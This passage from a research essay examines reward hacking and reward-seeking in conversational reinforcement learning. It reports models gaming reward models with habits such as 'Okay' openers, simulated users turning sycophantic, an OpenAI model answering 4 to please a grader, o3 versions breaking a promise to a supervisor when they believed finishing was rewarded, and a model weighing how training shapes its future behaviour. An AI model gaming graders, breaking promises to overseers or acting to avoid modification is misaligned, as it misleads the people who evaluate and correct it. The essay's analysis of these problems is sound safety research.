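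### Does a longer horizon make this worse in dialogue?

There is little direct evidence either way. Williams and colleagues tried horizons of up to ten steps and found no significant increase in harmful behaviour, but training was very unstable, which they attributed to their optimiser. If the method could not learn long strategies, this result does not show whether such strategies would be harmful.

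In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) provide a more recent comparison, in clinical counselling. Their reward model learned from psychologists' preferences between replies. When they trained a model on single replies, its reward kept rising while its score on MindEval, a separate test of mental health conversations, peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.37. The share of its replies beginning with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. The model also picked up other habits, such as packing several questions into one.

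The model then wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient and received the average score as its reward. The same rise and fall occurred, and the model exploited some of the same habits. The longer horizon evidently didn't prevent reward hacking, but these results provide no evidence that it added a new kind.

Improving the reward model beforehand was not enough either. Baldo and colleagues added about 15,000 examples of the exploited habits to its training data, but the policy mostly found different habits to exploit. It worked better to have a language model inspect samples throughout training and write new penalties as habits appeared. Late in single-turn training, the MindEval score was 3.84 with these penalties and 3.39 without them. The penalties also helped in multi-turn training.

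Tests on negotiation provide indirect evidence for the concern. The task in negotiation is to influence the other party, and Jiang and colleagues found that a longer horizon raised the average return. Training on whole conversations can therefore make a model better at steering someone when steering earns a higher reward. Whether it does so in ordinary conversation depends on how the reward is designed.

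Simulated users may make people seem easier to steer than they are. *PRISM-X* (2026) found that simulated users became highly sycophantic in their first reply to the model and more so in later turns, while human users changed only slightly. A longer horizon lets scores from these later, less realistic turns influence how the model learns to open a conversation, so it may learn to encourage an agreeableness that real users don't have.

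Training on real users would avoid this problem. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) proposes learning from users' conversations and expects major gains from continually updating a deployed model on them. It also calls for safer reward modelling. But a model that continually learns from its users' reactions is in the situation that Williams and colleagues simulated, except that the vulnerable users are real people.

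### Harm that nobody planned

A short horizon removes the model's incentive to plan for later gains, but it does not address unplanned harm, such as when a user splits a dangerous request across turns.

MONA prevents harm that builds up over several answers only if the overseer foresees it. Suppose each partial answer earns 0.2 for helpfulness and the complete set causes harm worth −20. The overseer should then give a negative score to any answer that raises the chance of harm by more than one percentage point, even if the request still looks innocent. A judge who reads the finished conversation only has to recognise that the complete set is harmful.

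MONA doesn't reward a model for the later success of a manipulative strategy that the overseer doesn't understand, but it also doesn't penalize an innocent-looking reply if the overseer doesn't understand how it leads to harm. Outcome rewards protect better against such replies, provided that the model cannot influence how the outcome is scored. A classifier that checks the transcript for dangerous content is harder for the model to influence than a user's satisfaction rating, although a model can learn to exploit a classifier too.

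### Pleasing the grader is a separate problem

An OpenAI model was asked for a random odd number, but it noticed stray text describing a grader that rewarded even numbers and answered 4. The conversation had no later turn for the answer to influence, so the length of the horizon made no difference.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines *reward-seeking* as acting on beliefs about what a grader rewards, where the grader may be a reward model, an evaluator or a monitor. A reward-seeking model can behave perfectly as long as it believes the grader rewards what its developers want, so ordinary tests may not reveal the reward-seeking.

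Their method changes those beliefs. They train one copy of a model on invented documents, such as articles and memos, which state that graders reward one thing and the company's leadership wants the opposite. They train a second copy on documents that state the reverse. If each copy then does what its documents say graders reward, the model is reward-seeking. The documents describe two parties with opposite wishes because a model told only what graders reward might assume that users want it too.

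*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* reports the results of applying this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a capabilities-focused training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then could finish its task only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Breaks promise if it believes the grader rewards finishing (%) | Breaks promise if it believes the grader rewards honesty (%) |
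|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40 | 24 |
| Late in training | 87 | 9 |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78. The late version was the more honest of the two when it believed honesty would be rewarded, so it would have ranked as safer on a test that visibly rewarded honesty. Later versions also sided more with the grader on choices of coding style, while their choices in conflicts that did not involve the grader changed much less.

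These experiments cover coding and agent tasks, not conversations with vulnerable users, and they did not vary the horizon, so they do not show that rewarding whole conversations causes reward-seeking. MONA would not necessarily prevent reward-seeking either, because an overseer's approval is also a grade that a model can seek. *Physics of RL* suggests that more varied training could be a cause. In its mathematical toy model, variety makes reward-seeking more likely because trying to please the grader works across many tasks. If that holds for real models, adding many kinds of user and attack to training could encourage reward-seeking even when each reply is scored separately.

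The two problems can also combine. Some reward-seekers might want approval for its own sake, while others might seek it to avoid modification and protect another goal. A model of the second kind would consider effects beyond the conversation, whatever horizon its developers had chosen. Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* lists an October 2026 report that the model GLM-5.3 sometimes considers how its actions in training will shape future behaviour. Højmark and colleagues warn that reward-seeking may be hard to train away, because a model that correctly guesses what the grader wants earns the same reward as one that shares its developers' aims.
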